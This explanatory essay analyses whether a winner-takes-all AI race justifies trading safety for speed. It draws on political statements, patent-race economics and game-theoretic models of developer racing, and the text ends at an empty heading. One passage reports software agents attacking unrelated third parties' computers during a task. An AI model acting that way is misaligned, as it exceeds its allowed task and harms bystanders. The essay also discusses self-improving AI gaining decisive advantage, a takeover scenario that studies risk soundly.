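# The AI race: does a winner-takes-all prize justify haste?

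## The claim that whoever is first takes everything

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The leading companies, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The leading states are the United States and China. Many people who run or govern this competition describe it as winner-takes-all, meaning that nearly all the reward goes to whoever comes first. Some of them infer that a competitor ought to hurry, even if that reduces safety. This matters to people outside the race too, because AI systems can harm them and preventing that harm takes time.

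President Donald Trump made a short version of the claim on September 13, 2026. Reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation, hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", Business Day reported. He repeated the phrase in capitals the next day in a social media post, which Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) reprints. In a December 4 speech, transcribed in RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026), he said "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human.

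Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further on September 8. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he told an audience in Washington, according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He added that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, and indicated that the large American defence budget would then fail to protect the country. NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI* quotes his conclusion: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

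Neither man rules out every precaution, but both resist a slower pace. In November Trump said that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "some joint guardrails", though he gave no specifics, according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). Bessent described a dialogue with Beijing that covers testing methods and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

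### The argument in steps

These are slogans, and neither speaker has set out the reasoning in full. Spelt out, it runs roughly like this:

1. The prize for coming first is far larger than the prize for coming second.
2. Care costs time.
3. Rivals will not wait.
4. Therefore haste is justified.

The opening premise is about the gap between first and second prize, and the size of first prize alone doesn't determine whether haste is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers have equal chances of winning, first place is worth 100 and second place is worth 20. If one hurries while the other stays careful, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, for an expected gain of 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16. If it also loses 5 through recalls, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, hurrying is still worthwhile. But if second place is worth 90, the expected gain falls to 0.2 × (100 −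 90) = 2, which is less than the loss of 5, so hurrying is no longer worthwhile even though first place is still worth 100.

The least contested step is that care takes time. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say care includes testing a system during development, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it if it falls short. All of this uses money and staff that could have gone into speed. Safety work may well contribute something to speed, but their claim holds as long as it contributes less than other uses of the same resources would.

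Each side in the AI race can predict that its rivals will not wait. According to NDTV Profit's article, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, the Centre for China and Globalisation, said that China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance, and that this was why it pushed forward so hard. Each side cites the other's determination as the reason for its own, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling.

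Trump has also offered a different argument for haste. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report his view that winning would itself help to address the risks. On that view, haste is a kind of safety measure because it puts the technology in better hands. Getting there first may avert the danger if it comes mainly from what a hostile government would do with finished AI, but winning would come too late to help if the main danger is the hurried system itself.

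### Explaining haste and justifying it

The argument mixes two claims: that a large prize for coming first makes developers hasty, and that they are right to be hasty. The first can be true even if the second is false. For example, a driver who is late for a flight has a strong reason to speed, and anyone who knows about the flight can predict the speeding, but pedestrians on the route have no reason to accept the flight as an excuse.

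The invented numbers above support only the descriptive claim, because they include the harm haste does to the developer but not the harm it does to everyone else. We can call this omitted danger the hazard externality: the part of the danger a developer creates that falls on others, and that it therefore leaves out of its own calculations. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, gives an example from the summer of 2026, when a group of software agents built by OpenAI attacked third parties' computers that were unrelated to the agents' task. Sinha points out that customers' choices of supplier don't put a price on that kind of damage.

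The descriptive claim justifies haste only with a further premise, roughly that the good of winning, counted for everyone whom the haste endangers, outweighs the extra danger. This does not follow from the premises about prizes, time and rivals. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who thought the further premise plainly false for companies. Greene held that racing at the expense of safety makes sense only for someone who expects a disproportionate share of the benefits, and he called it selfishness.

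Greene's objection is weaker against a government, which can say it seeks the prize on behalf of its citizens. But people in other countries also bear the danger, and they get no share of the prize.

One can therefore consistently accept the descriptive claim and reject the justification. Askell and colleagues come close to doing this. They expect competition to reduce investment in safety, regard this as a problem, and devote much of their paper to ways companies could cooperate to avoid it.

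Believing in a huge prize is enough to make developers hurry, but they are right to hurry only if the prize exists. A false belief in a winner-takes-all contest would therefore produce the same haste without justifying it. This means public statements about the prize matter even if they are wrong. Sinha applies a formal model of a two-player race to the remarks by Trump and Bessent, and concludes that the remarks put the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement both sides could rationally accept.

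### Three prizes under one name

"Winning AI" can mean at least three things: leading a commercial market, giving one state an advantage over another, or controlling AI that improves itself.

The most familiar prize is commercial. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, say it includes market share, access to the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards. Companies are also competing for investment. Business Day noted in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each new capability could help to justify the next round of funding. Elon Musk, who now runs the developer xAI, said in 2017 that if your company does not race, its competitors "will crush you" (quoted in Conn). But a company that comes second in an ordinary market usually still has customers.

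Bessent's remarks are about the national prize, the military and economic power that governments compete for. The country that comes second still has an army, an economy and AI of its own, and the question is how much those would still be worth.

Control of self-improving AI is the prize that comes closest to "everything". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each improvement speeds up the next, a small lead could become decisive, meaning that rivals can no longer catch up or resist. Askell and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an extreme case, an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In 2019 they called the argument that a lead would grow this way speculative. By September 2026 Amodei was citing AI's growing ability to improve itself as one of the main reasons for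 slowing down.

Trump's December speech, at the groundbreaking of a chip factory in Phoenix, mentioned all three prizes. The Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* describes the event as a chance to turn the conversation about AI back to jobs and the economy. Trump spoke of keeping America the "superintelligence superpower", which is a national aim, and of winning superintelligence itself. He also acknowledged that superintelligence might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care.

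Treating the different prizes as one makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the evidence tends to come from one prize and the stakes from another. Fierce competition for customers is easy to observe, but it does not show that the loser faces ruin, let alone conquest. When one American developer overtakes another, the loser may suffer badly without any change in the American lead over China. So the national prize gives Anthropic no direct reason to hurry past OpenAI. A defender can answer that rivalry at home keeps the country ahead. That may be true, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

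### The vocabulary of races

A single job vacancy is a winner-takes-all contest because one applicant gets the salary and the others get nothing, however good they were. Most contests are less extreme. Professional golf, such as the tournament Trump was watching in Doonbeg, pays the champion the most but also pays many of the other players. Askell and colleagues call this a "winner takes more" race, in which each place is worth less than the one above it.

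First-mover advantage is any lasting gain, large or small, that comes from being first. The first café in a new railway station gets the spot by the main entrance, and its regulars collect loyalty-card stamps that they would lose by going elsewhere. That loss is a switching cost, meaning the money, time or quality a customer gives up by changing supplier. In AI, the scarce resources that a first mover can secure are computer hardware, data and skilled researchers. But the second café has advantages too, because its owner can see which cakes sell and what the health inspector objects to. Askell and colleagues list similar advantages for technology companies that move later, such as benefiting from the leader's research without paying for it and having a clearer view of the market and the rules. They also cite studies in which the advantages of moving late often outweigh those of moving first.

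In a collective-action problem, each party does what suits it best, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. At a concert, for example, one person stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand as well, and soon everyone is standing with the same view as before. Outsiders can gain or lose from such problems. Askell and colleagues contrast a price war, in which the companies suffer and the customers gain, with pollution, in which the public suffers.

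A race to the bottom on safety is the same kind of problem as pollution. Suppose two pizza shops compete on delivery time. One stops checking the brakes on its scooters, the other does the same to keep up, and both end up with the same share of the trade as before and more accidents. The same thing happens to the two developers in the invented example. If first place is worth 100 and second place 20, each developer can expect 60 when both are careful. When both hurry, each still has an even chance of winning but loses 5 by hurrying, so it can expect 55. Yet neither dares to be careful alone, because a careful developer facing a hasty one can expect only 44, less than if it hurried too.

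Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, but they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, legal liability and market pressure penalize companies for safety failures. In 2025, Grey and Segerie judged that AI largely lacked these restraints.

A race to the bottom can start without a winner-takes-all prize. According to Askell and colleagues' analysis, a moderate first-mover advantage is enough if several companies are close together and none has secured the lead. The race need not have a finish line, since companies may hurry indefinitely just to stay in front. The claim that companies are racing could therefore be true even if the prize were much smaller. The claim that their haste is justified depends more on the size of the prize, because a graver danger takes a bigger prize to outweigh it. Someone who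 defends taking catastrophic risks needs the prize to be close to "everything".

### From patent races to AI races

Economists worked out much of this logic for patents, where the law really does reserve a prize for whoever is first. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined *n* identical firms in pursuit of one invention. Firm *i* spends an amount $x_i$ on research, which buys it a rate of discovery $h(x_i)$. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reformulation of the model, describe the rewards as available only to the first firm. If the contest runs until somebody succeeds, firm *i*'s chance of being that somebody is its share of the total rate:

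$$\frac{h(x_i)}{h(x_1)+h(x_2)+\dots+h(x_n)}$$

As more firms enter, each spends less, but the invention arrives sooner. Loury also found that firms spend more than is best for society and that too many enter, because each ignores how its own effort reduces the others' chances. So even at an early stage, before anyone had added a danger to the public, the theory explained haste without justifying it.

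Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, pointed out that nobody can pull ahead in a model like Loury's, because past research does not improve a firm's chances today. In their own model, experience accumulates. If both firms would lose money by staying in to the end and the follower cannot overtake, even a tiny head start makes the follower drop out at once. If overtaking is possible, the firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the laggard gives up if the gap grows too wide. So a huge prize for the winner does not guarantee that rivals will keep competing.

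A beaten rival can also remain a threat. *Publish or Perish*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, criticises patent scholars for treating the loser as a good sport who quietly vanishes from the scene. A firm that is about to lose can publish its findings, which may prevent the leader from getting a patent at all. AI has a rough parallel in open-weight models, which their developers release for anyone to download and run. Bloomberg reported American worries about Chinese models of this kind that were nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the cost. A laggard that gives away something close to the leader's product reduces the leader's prize.

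In the patent models, the only harm from haste is wasted money. The literature on AI races added harm to people, starting with *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013, published in a journal in 2016), which models teams that gain speed by skimping on precautions. In 2017 the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines for the field, called on developers to cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety. Askell and colleagues then applied the analysis to competing companies. They presented it as a study of pessimistic scenarios and conceded that AI might offer no first-mover advantage at all. Six years later, Grey and Segerie wrote without that reservation that AI development increasingly resembles a "winner-take-all" contest.

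## How a prize for coming first lowers safety in theory

Armstrong and colleagues reduced the temptation to skimp on precautions to a few lines of algebra, which later models extend or dispute.

In one model of the AI race, each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

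A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's success is worth $1-e$, where $e$ is the "enmity" between the teams, or how much worse a rival's win is than one's own. At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. Enmity can represent the commercial gap between first and second prize as well as hatred. In a pure winner-takes-all contest, enmity is 1 because a rival's success leaves the losing team with nothing, just as a disaster would.

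### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below $s-\Delta$. That would give it a payoff of about $s-\Delta$, since a winner's payoff is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it accepts defeat instead, it gets $(1-e)s$. So undercutting the leader pays when

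$$s-\Delta>(1-e)s, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad s>\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

A leader that starts out fully safe may therefore invite the follower to cut corners. The leader then has to cut some of its own to get back in front, the follower cuts more, and so on. The descent stops when the leader's safety reaches $\Delta/e$, because the follower no longer gains by undercutting. The leader has no reason to go lower, since it is already winning and would only add to its own risk. Safety can't exceed 1, so the result is

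$$s_{\text{leader}}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{e}\right),$$

which matches the formula in the paper. With a lead of 0.1, it gives the following risks:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

At enmity 1, the follower gets nothing by losing, so it would accept any risk in order to win. The leader can be sure of winning only once the follower has no precautions left to drop. At enmity 0.1, the leader can be completely safe. The follower could still win by accepting a 10% risk of disaster, but its expected payoff would be 0.9, the same as if it lost.

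Halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk by only ten percentage points. When the race is close, the leader can be careful only if the gap between the prizes is small. A longer lead also helps. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.5 lowers the risk to 50%.

Extra teams raise the risk because they tend to shrink the lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

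These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each unit of safety reduces a team's capability by exactly one unit, and no customer or court penalizes a careless team. Teams do have one strong reason to be careful, because a disaster wipes out the winner's own prize, but the leader in the example still accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

### Sharing the prize

Developers could shrink the gap between first and second prize with a windfall clause, a promise to give away much of any enormous profits they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the Armstrong model.

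The winner gives a share $\tau$ of its profits to good causes. Both teams value the donations, though usually less than they value their own profits. Let $d$ measure the shortfall: at 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. Multiplying out the payoffs shows that the teams behave exactly as before, except that a lower enmity takes the place of $e$:

$$e_{\text{new}}=e\times\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

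With a lead of 0.1, an original enmity of 1 and a $d$ of 0.4, requiring the winner to give away half its profits lowers enmity to 0.625 and raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.16, but the risk of disaster falls only from 90% to 84%. Eliminating the risk takes a pledge of about 94%. The leader's expected payoff is then about 0.63, compared with 0.1 without a pledge, because although it keeps only 6% of the profits, it places some value on the donations and no longer faces a probable disaster.

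Developers might hesitate to bind themselves while their competitors stay free. In the version that Bova and colleagues analyse, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. They find that teams have more to gain from signing when the race is more dangerous, and that teams that signed early would rarely want to abandon the clause altogether after learning who is ahead. However, a leader that would have been fully safe anyway has nothing to gain from the clause.

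Enforcing a windfall clause is a harder problem. The money is due only after somebody has won, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Enforcement therefore becomes more difficult as the prize grows from ordinary commercial profit towards "everything".

### More rivals, and racing at a loss

In the Armstrong model, a team never takes part at an expected loss, because the worst possible payoff is 0. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) drops this restriction. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe.

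If more firms divide the same total resources, they put a larger part of them into speed. A firm with no rivals gains from speed only by getting its product sooner, but a firm with rivals also gains by taking some of their chance of winning, as in Loury's patent races.

When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

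As an invented example, suppose four firms have equal chances of being first, and AGI brings a 60% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 100 and the others get 0. The winner can then expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, and each loser can expect −60. A firm that races can therefore expect 0.25 × (−20) + 0.75 × (−60) = −50. If it drops out while the others continue and the risk stays the same, it can expect −60. So each firm races, although each would do better if none of them did, because they would all get 0.

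Even a much worse catastrophe would not deter the firms. If each firm lost 1,000 in it, racing would be worth −590 and dropping out −600, so racing would still be better by 10. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about when to deploy AGI. The loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so its size does not deter anyone.

This cancellation depends on the danger staying the same when one firm leaves. Suppose that dropping out lowers the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 50%. With a loss of 100, the firm can expect −50 whether it stays in the race or drops out. With a loss of 1,000, it can expect −590 if it stays and −500 if it drops out, so dropping out is far better. A developer that says its restraint would make no difference is therefore making a factual claim, and much of its case for racing depends on whether that claim is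 true.

The number of firms also matters for policy. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. This can still reduce the danger if there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number of firms it increases the danger. So restricting computing power could backfire in a concentrated industry, although it might help in a crowded one. The researchers also find that a government project that puts safety ahead of speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

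### How much of the haste comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect by modeling three developers during a "takeoff period". This period begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan compares how fast the developers would get through it if they raced and if a common rule set the same pace for all of them.

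The calculation starts with computing power, or compute, which doubles every six months. Each developer divides its own compute between customers, capability research and safety research. A racing developer puts 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research, and takes 18 months. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. If a developer puts a share $x$ of its compute into capability research, the number of months $T$ that it needs follows from

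$$2^{T/12}=1+\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\,\left(2^{18/12}-1\right).$$

Cutting the share from 50% to 25% adds only about four months, because a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage. Extending the period to 69 months requires cutting the share to 0.06%, which almost stops capability research while the supply of compute grows.

The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophic failure or loss of control becomes likely. Part of it comes from having a dangerous system in use, and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training more capable systems whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both parts, and a year of it at the baseline level cuts the later hazard by about 64%. If $H$ is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. Gan sets $H$ at 1.39 for racing developers, which makes the probability 75%.

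Delay gives safety research more time, but it also means more months with dangerous systems in use. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one month's delay "the value of a month", which is 0.083 at the racing pace. A month's delay by all three developers would lower $H$ from 1.39 to about 1.30, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If people learned nothing from safety research in that time, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

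In Gan's baseline, each month of head start raises a developer's odds against any one rival by about 8%. A developer that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% when all three are level. The prize is half of the total value at stake, and the losers keep businesses of their own, so the haste in this baseline doesn't depend on the winner taking everything.

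Waiting another month lowers a developer's expected payoff by 0.25% because its income arrives later, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse. If it waits alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three developers would remove by waiting together. So it would choose to wait alone only if the safety gained from all three waiting a month were worth at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, of its expected payoff.

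Under a common rule, all three developers wait together, so nobody's odds of winning change. The only loss is the 0.25%, which they can weigh against the whole reduction in hazard. To justify another month's delay, the reduction in hazard must therefore be 33 times as large in the race as under the rule.

The contest for the prize and the hazard externality create this difference. The externality here includes only the danger to the other developers. Gan's baseline shows what happens when one or both of these forces are absent. The 37 months in the table follow from the formula above.

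| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which force we remove first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction needed to reach the risk under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. Neither order is the correct one, because the two forces multiply each other. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

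Reaching 6% requires a delay of more than four years. If the rule can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best it can achieve is 47%.

More safety research helps less than one might expect if developers remain free to choose their speed. If each had to put 25% of its compute into safety, the common rule would lower the risk to 4.1%. But racing developers would put all the rest into capability research, and their risk would still be 53.6%.

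More developers also make the race faster. In Gan's model, two developers would put 11% of their compute into capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would put in 95%, with an 81% chance. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but their model divides a fixed amount of resources among the firms, whereas each developer in Gan's brings its own compute. In one variant of Gan's model, each newcomer also adds its own danger to the total. Individual developers can then slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case tested, up to five developers.

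### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan says that all of these percentages describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments rather than measurements, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, and then chose the contest's sensitivity to speed so that this split would be their best choice. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize must reward speed if developers race this fast and the other assumptions are right, but it can't show that they would race this fast.

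The share of the added risk that we attribute to the contest depends on how dangerous we assume racing is. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%. The contest explains 69% of this difference if we remove it before the hazard externality and 20% if we remove it after, which averages to 44%. The hazard externality then explains more than half.

If the racing risk is below about 11.8%, Gan's model can't be fitted, because impatience for income and the hazard externality would push developers past the assumed 50% even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are between 5% and 10%. These estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be somewhat lower than the racing risk used in the model. Still, someone who thinks the danger is that small can't use the model to blame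 the prize for the haste.

The fit also fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, because no level of sensitivity to speed then makes 50% of compute the best share to put into capability research. If the contest rewards a head start as strongly as in the baseline, developers facing a period of 9 or 12 months still race, putting 95% of their compute into capability research.

Gan's common rule serves the three developers' joint interests, not the public's. The model leaves out the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would be a reason to go more slowly, and what customers gain from better AI, a reason to go faster.

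### When one developer slows down

A common rule needs somebody to impose it, but a single cautious developer may be able to slow the race without one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment has to be credible because rivals have no reason to slow down if the firm can quietly break its promise.

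Gan's results are less hopeful. In the baseline, if one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level under a common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

In this model, rivals may speed up when one developer holds back. Their chances of winning improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But their chances also move closer to even, where an extra month's lead makes the most difference, and that is a reason to speed up.

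If one developer slows down slightly, its rivals slow down in response only if the prize is worth more than $N(N-2)$ times the business that each developer keeps whether it wins or loses, where $N$ is the number of developers. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be worth more than 3 times as much as that business, and with four, more than 8 times. Gan's baseline has three developers and a ratio of exactly 3, so the others don't react to a slight slowdown by one.

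The two papers agree that rivals can respond to restraint with restraint, but Gan finds the response weaker and less dependable. Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not last, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. For similar reasons, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that lets each company set its own pace.

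Gan's developers choose one research share and keep it for the whole period. Real developers can watch each other and change course, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. The firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety level. They can either race at top speed or practise pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety does.

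Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, $\beta$ the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's capability, and $g$ the safe speed as a fraction of top speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If the hazard of racing is lower than this, both firms do better by racing than by pacing, and permanent pacing is impossible.

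Suppose that the rival will race whatever happens. A firm that keeps pace with safety then gives up growth of $(1-g)\alpha$, a larger sacrifice because its rival no longer slows down in return. If the hazard exceeds even this amount, a firm gains by slowing down for a while on its own. Permanent racing then can't be an equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, in which firms respond only to their current positions.

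In an example from the paper, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, which puts the two thresholds at 0.5 and 1. A hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so each firm will do what it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or pacing, though each would rather that both paced. A firm with a small lead might slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival joins it in pacing, both stay safe permanently. If the rival races on, the slowdown lowers the leader's expected profit by about 1.5%, so the leader prefers to race from the start.

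Developers in this middle range could slow down together without a government forcing them, if each expected the others to do the same. Public statements that rivals will never wait make a joint slowdown less likely. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), describes a similar situation for firms that can stop but not start again. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does.

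Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster and when firms are more patient. But the model has only two firms, and neither can make the other's product worthless. Coordination would presumably be harder among five or six developers, some in different countries.

### What rivals know about each other

Cooperation of this kind depends on noticing when a rival has started racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a system and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. If safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing too. In the range where the threat of a race holds the firms back, they keep pacing themselves only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh infer that developers could benefit from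 letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal progress.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In one case they model, there are two teams with an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. The average risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows the other's. Knowledge raises the risk because teams that find out they are close together have a reason to cut corners.

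The two results differ mainly because of what the teams can do with the information. In the Armstrong model, teams choose once, so knowing that a rival is close can only change how much safety they give up for speed. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose continually, so each can use the information to check whether the other is keeping a bargain. Disclosure is thus more likely to help if developers have such a bargain. Without one, publishing a ranking that shows their capabilities are close could make the race worse.

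Gan considers a more radical form of openness, in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. In the model, this slows developers to the pace of the common rule because nobody can get ahead, so there is no contest. Each developer's research also moves everyone forward together, so each takes the whole hazard into account when deciding how much research to do.

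This holds only if developers publish all their research immediately. A developer that delays publication gets a head start for the length of the delay, and one that keeps research secret again has a motive to race. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the theoretical model leaves out. Releasing a finished AI system months after building it is very different from what Gan describes.

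Competition may also make developers too slow, because they can learn from each other's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two firms that can release a product now or test it first and decide later. A release reveals whether the product is safe and, because the firms use similar technology, gives the rival a good idea of whether its own product is safe. If testing is unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to go first, even when their joint profits would be higher if both released at once.

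The same model can also produce a race to the bottom. The firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its product turns out to be safe. This advantage can tempt both firms to release before testing, even if it is too small to shut out the latecomer. Sometimes both firms would be willing to wait if each knew that the other would, but they release early for fear of missing out. Which problem arises depends partly on how likely the products are to be unsafe. As that probability rises, a race to the bottom gives way to excessive waiting. When it is high enough, neither firm releases early, which also maximizes their joint profits.

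Choi and colleagues also show that a developer that ignores some of the harm it causes is not necessarily too hasty, because it also ignores some of the good it does. Customers gain more from a product than they pay for it. If a single firm's product is worth 1 to the firm and 4 to its customers when safe, but does harm of 100 when unsafe, the law gives the firm the right incentives by making it liable for 100 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20. The firm releases too readily if its liability is lower and is too cautious if it is higher. With two competing firms, however, even the right liability can leave both releasing too early, because each still wants to be first.

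## Evidence on whether competition makes people and laboratories less careful

The theoretical models predict what developers will do if each does whatever benefits it most. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by running small-scale races with volunteers and by studying scientists who compete to publish first. Nobody can run such an experiment on AI companies, so the evidence about them comes mainly from their own safety policies and announcements.

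### A race with a safe and an unsafe move

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which players race through a fixed number of development steps towards a large prize. In each round, a player chooses either Safe, which costs a little and moves them forward one step, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and moves them further (1.5 steps in the main example). The faster player also gets a small reward each round.

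A player who chooses Unsafe every time has a probability $p$ of a setback that destroys everything it has earned, and one who chooses it half the time has a probability of $p/2$. In a simple form of regulation, an inspector may also catch an Unsafe move, and the player then earns nothing that round.

Suppose the prize is so large that we can ignore the smaller rewards and costs. Let half the prize, won at the safe pace, be worth 1. Unsafe players move $s$ times as fast, so they can win $s$ times as much in the same period, but on average they keep only a fraction $1-p$ of it. If two safe players race each other, each gets 1. If two unsafe players do, each gets $s(1-p)$. Both are therefore better off being safe when

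$$p>1-\frac{1}{s},$$

which is 33% when $s$ is 1.5.

Safety needs a higher risk than that to spread. An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth $2s(1-p)$, and the safe player gets nothing. So a player who is equally likely to meet either type can expect $\tfrac{1}{2}$ from playing safe and $\tfrac{3}{2}s(1-p)$ from playing unsafe. Playing safe is better only when

$$p>1-\frac{1}{3s},$$

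or 78% in the same example.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is earning more. If the risk is above 78%, safe play takes over. Between 33% and 78%, the players face a collective-action problem: they drift into unsafe play, although they would all earn more if everyone played safe. Below 33%, the players as a group earn more from unsafe play, but this leaves out any harm to people outside the race.

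These thresholds hold only when the prize is close. In one set of simulations, the prize is 10,000 and the ordinary reward is 4 a round. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 a step, far more than the ordinary reward. If it takes a million steps, the prize is worth 0.01 a step, and players do better by protecting their regular income. At a risk of 60%, unsafe players dominate short races and careful players dominate long ones. In this game, the temptation to play unsafely depends on how large the prize is compared with income from ordinary business, as does the case for haste.

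### What people did in the game

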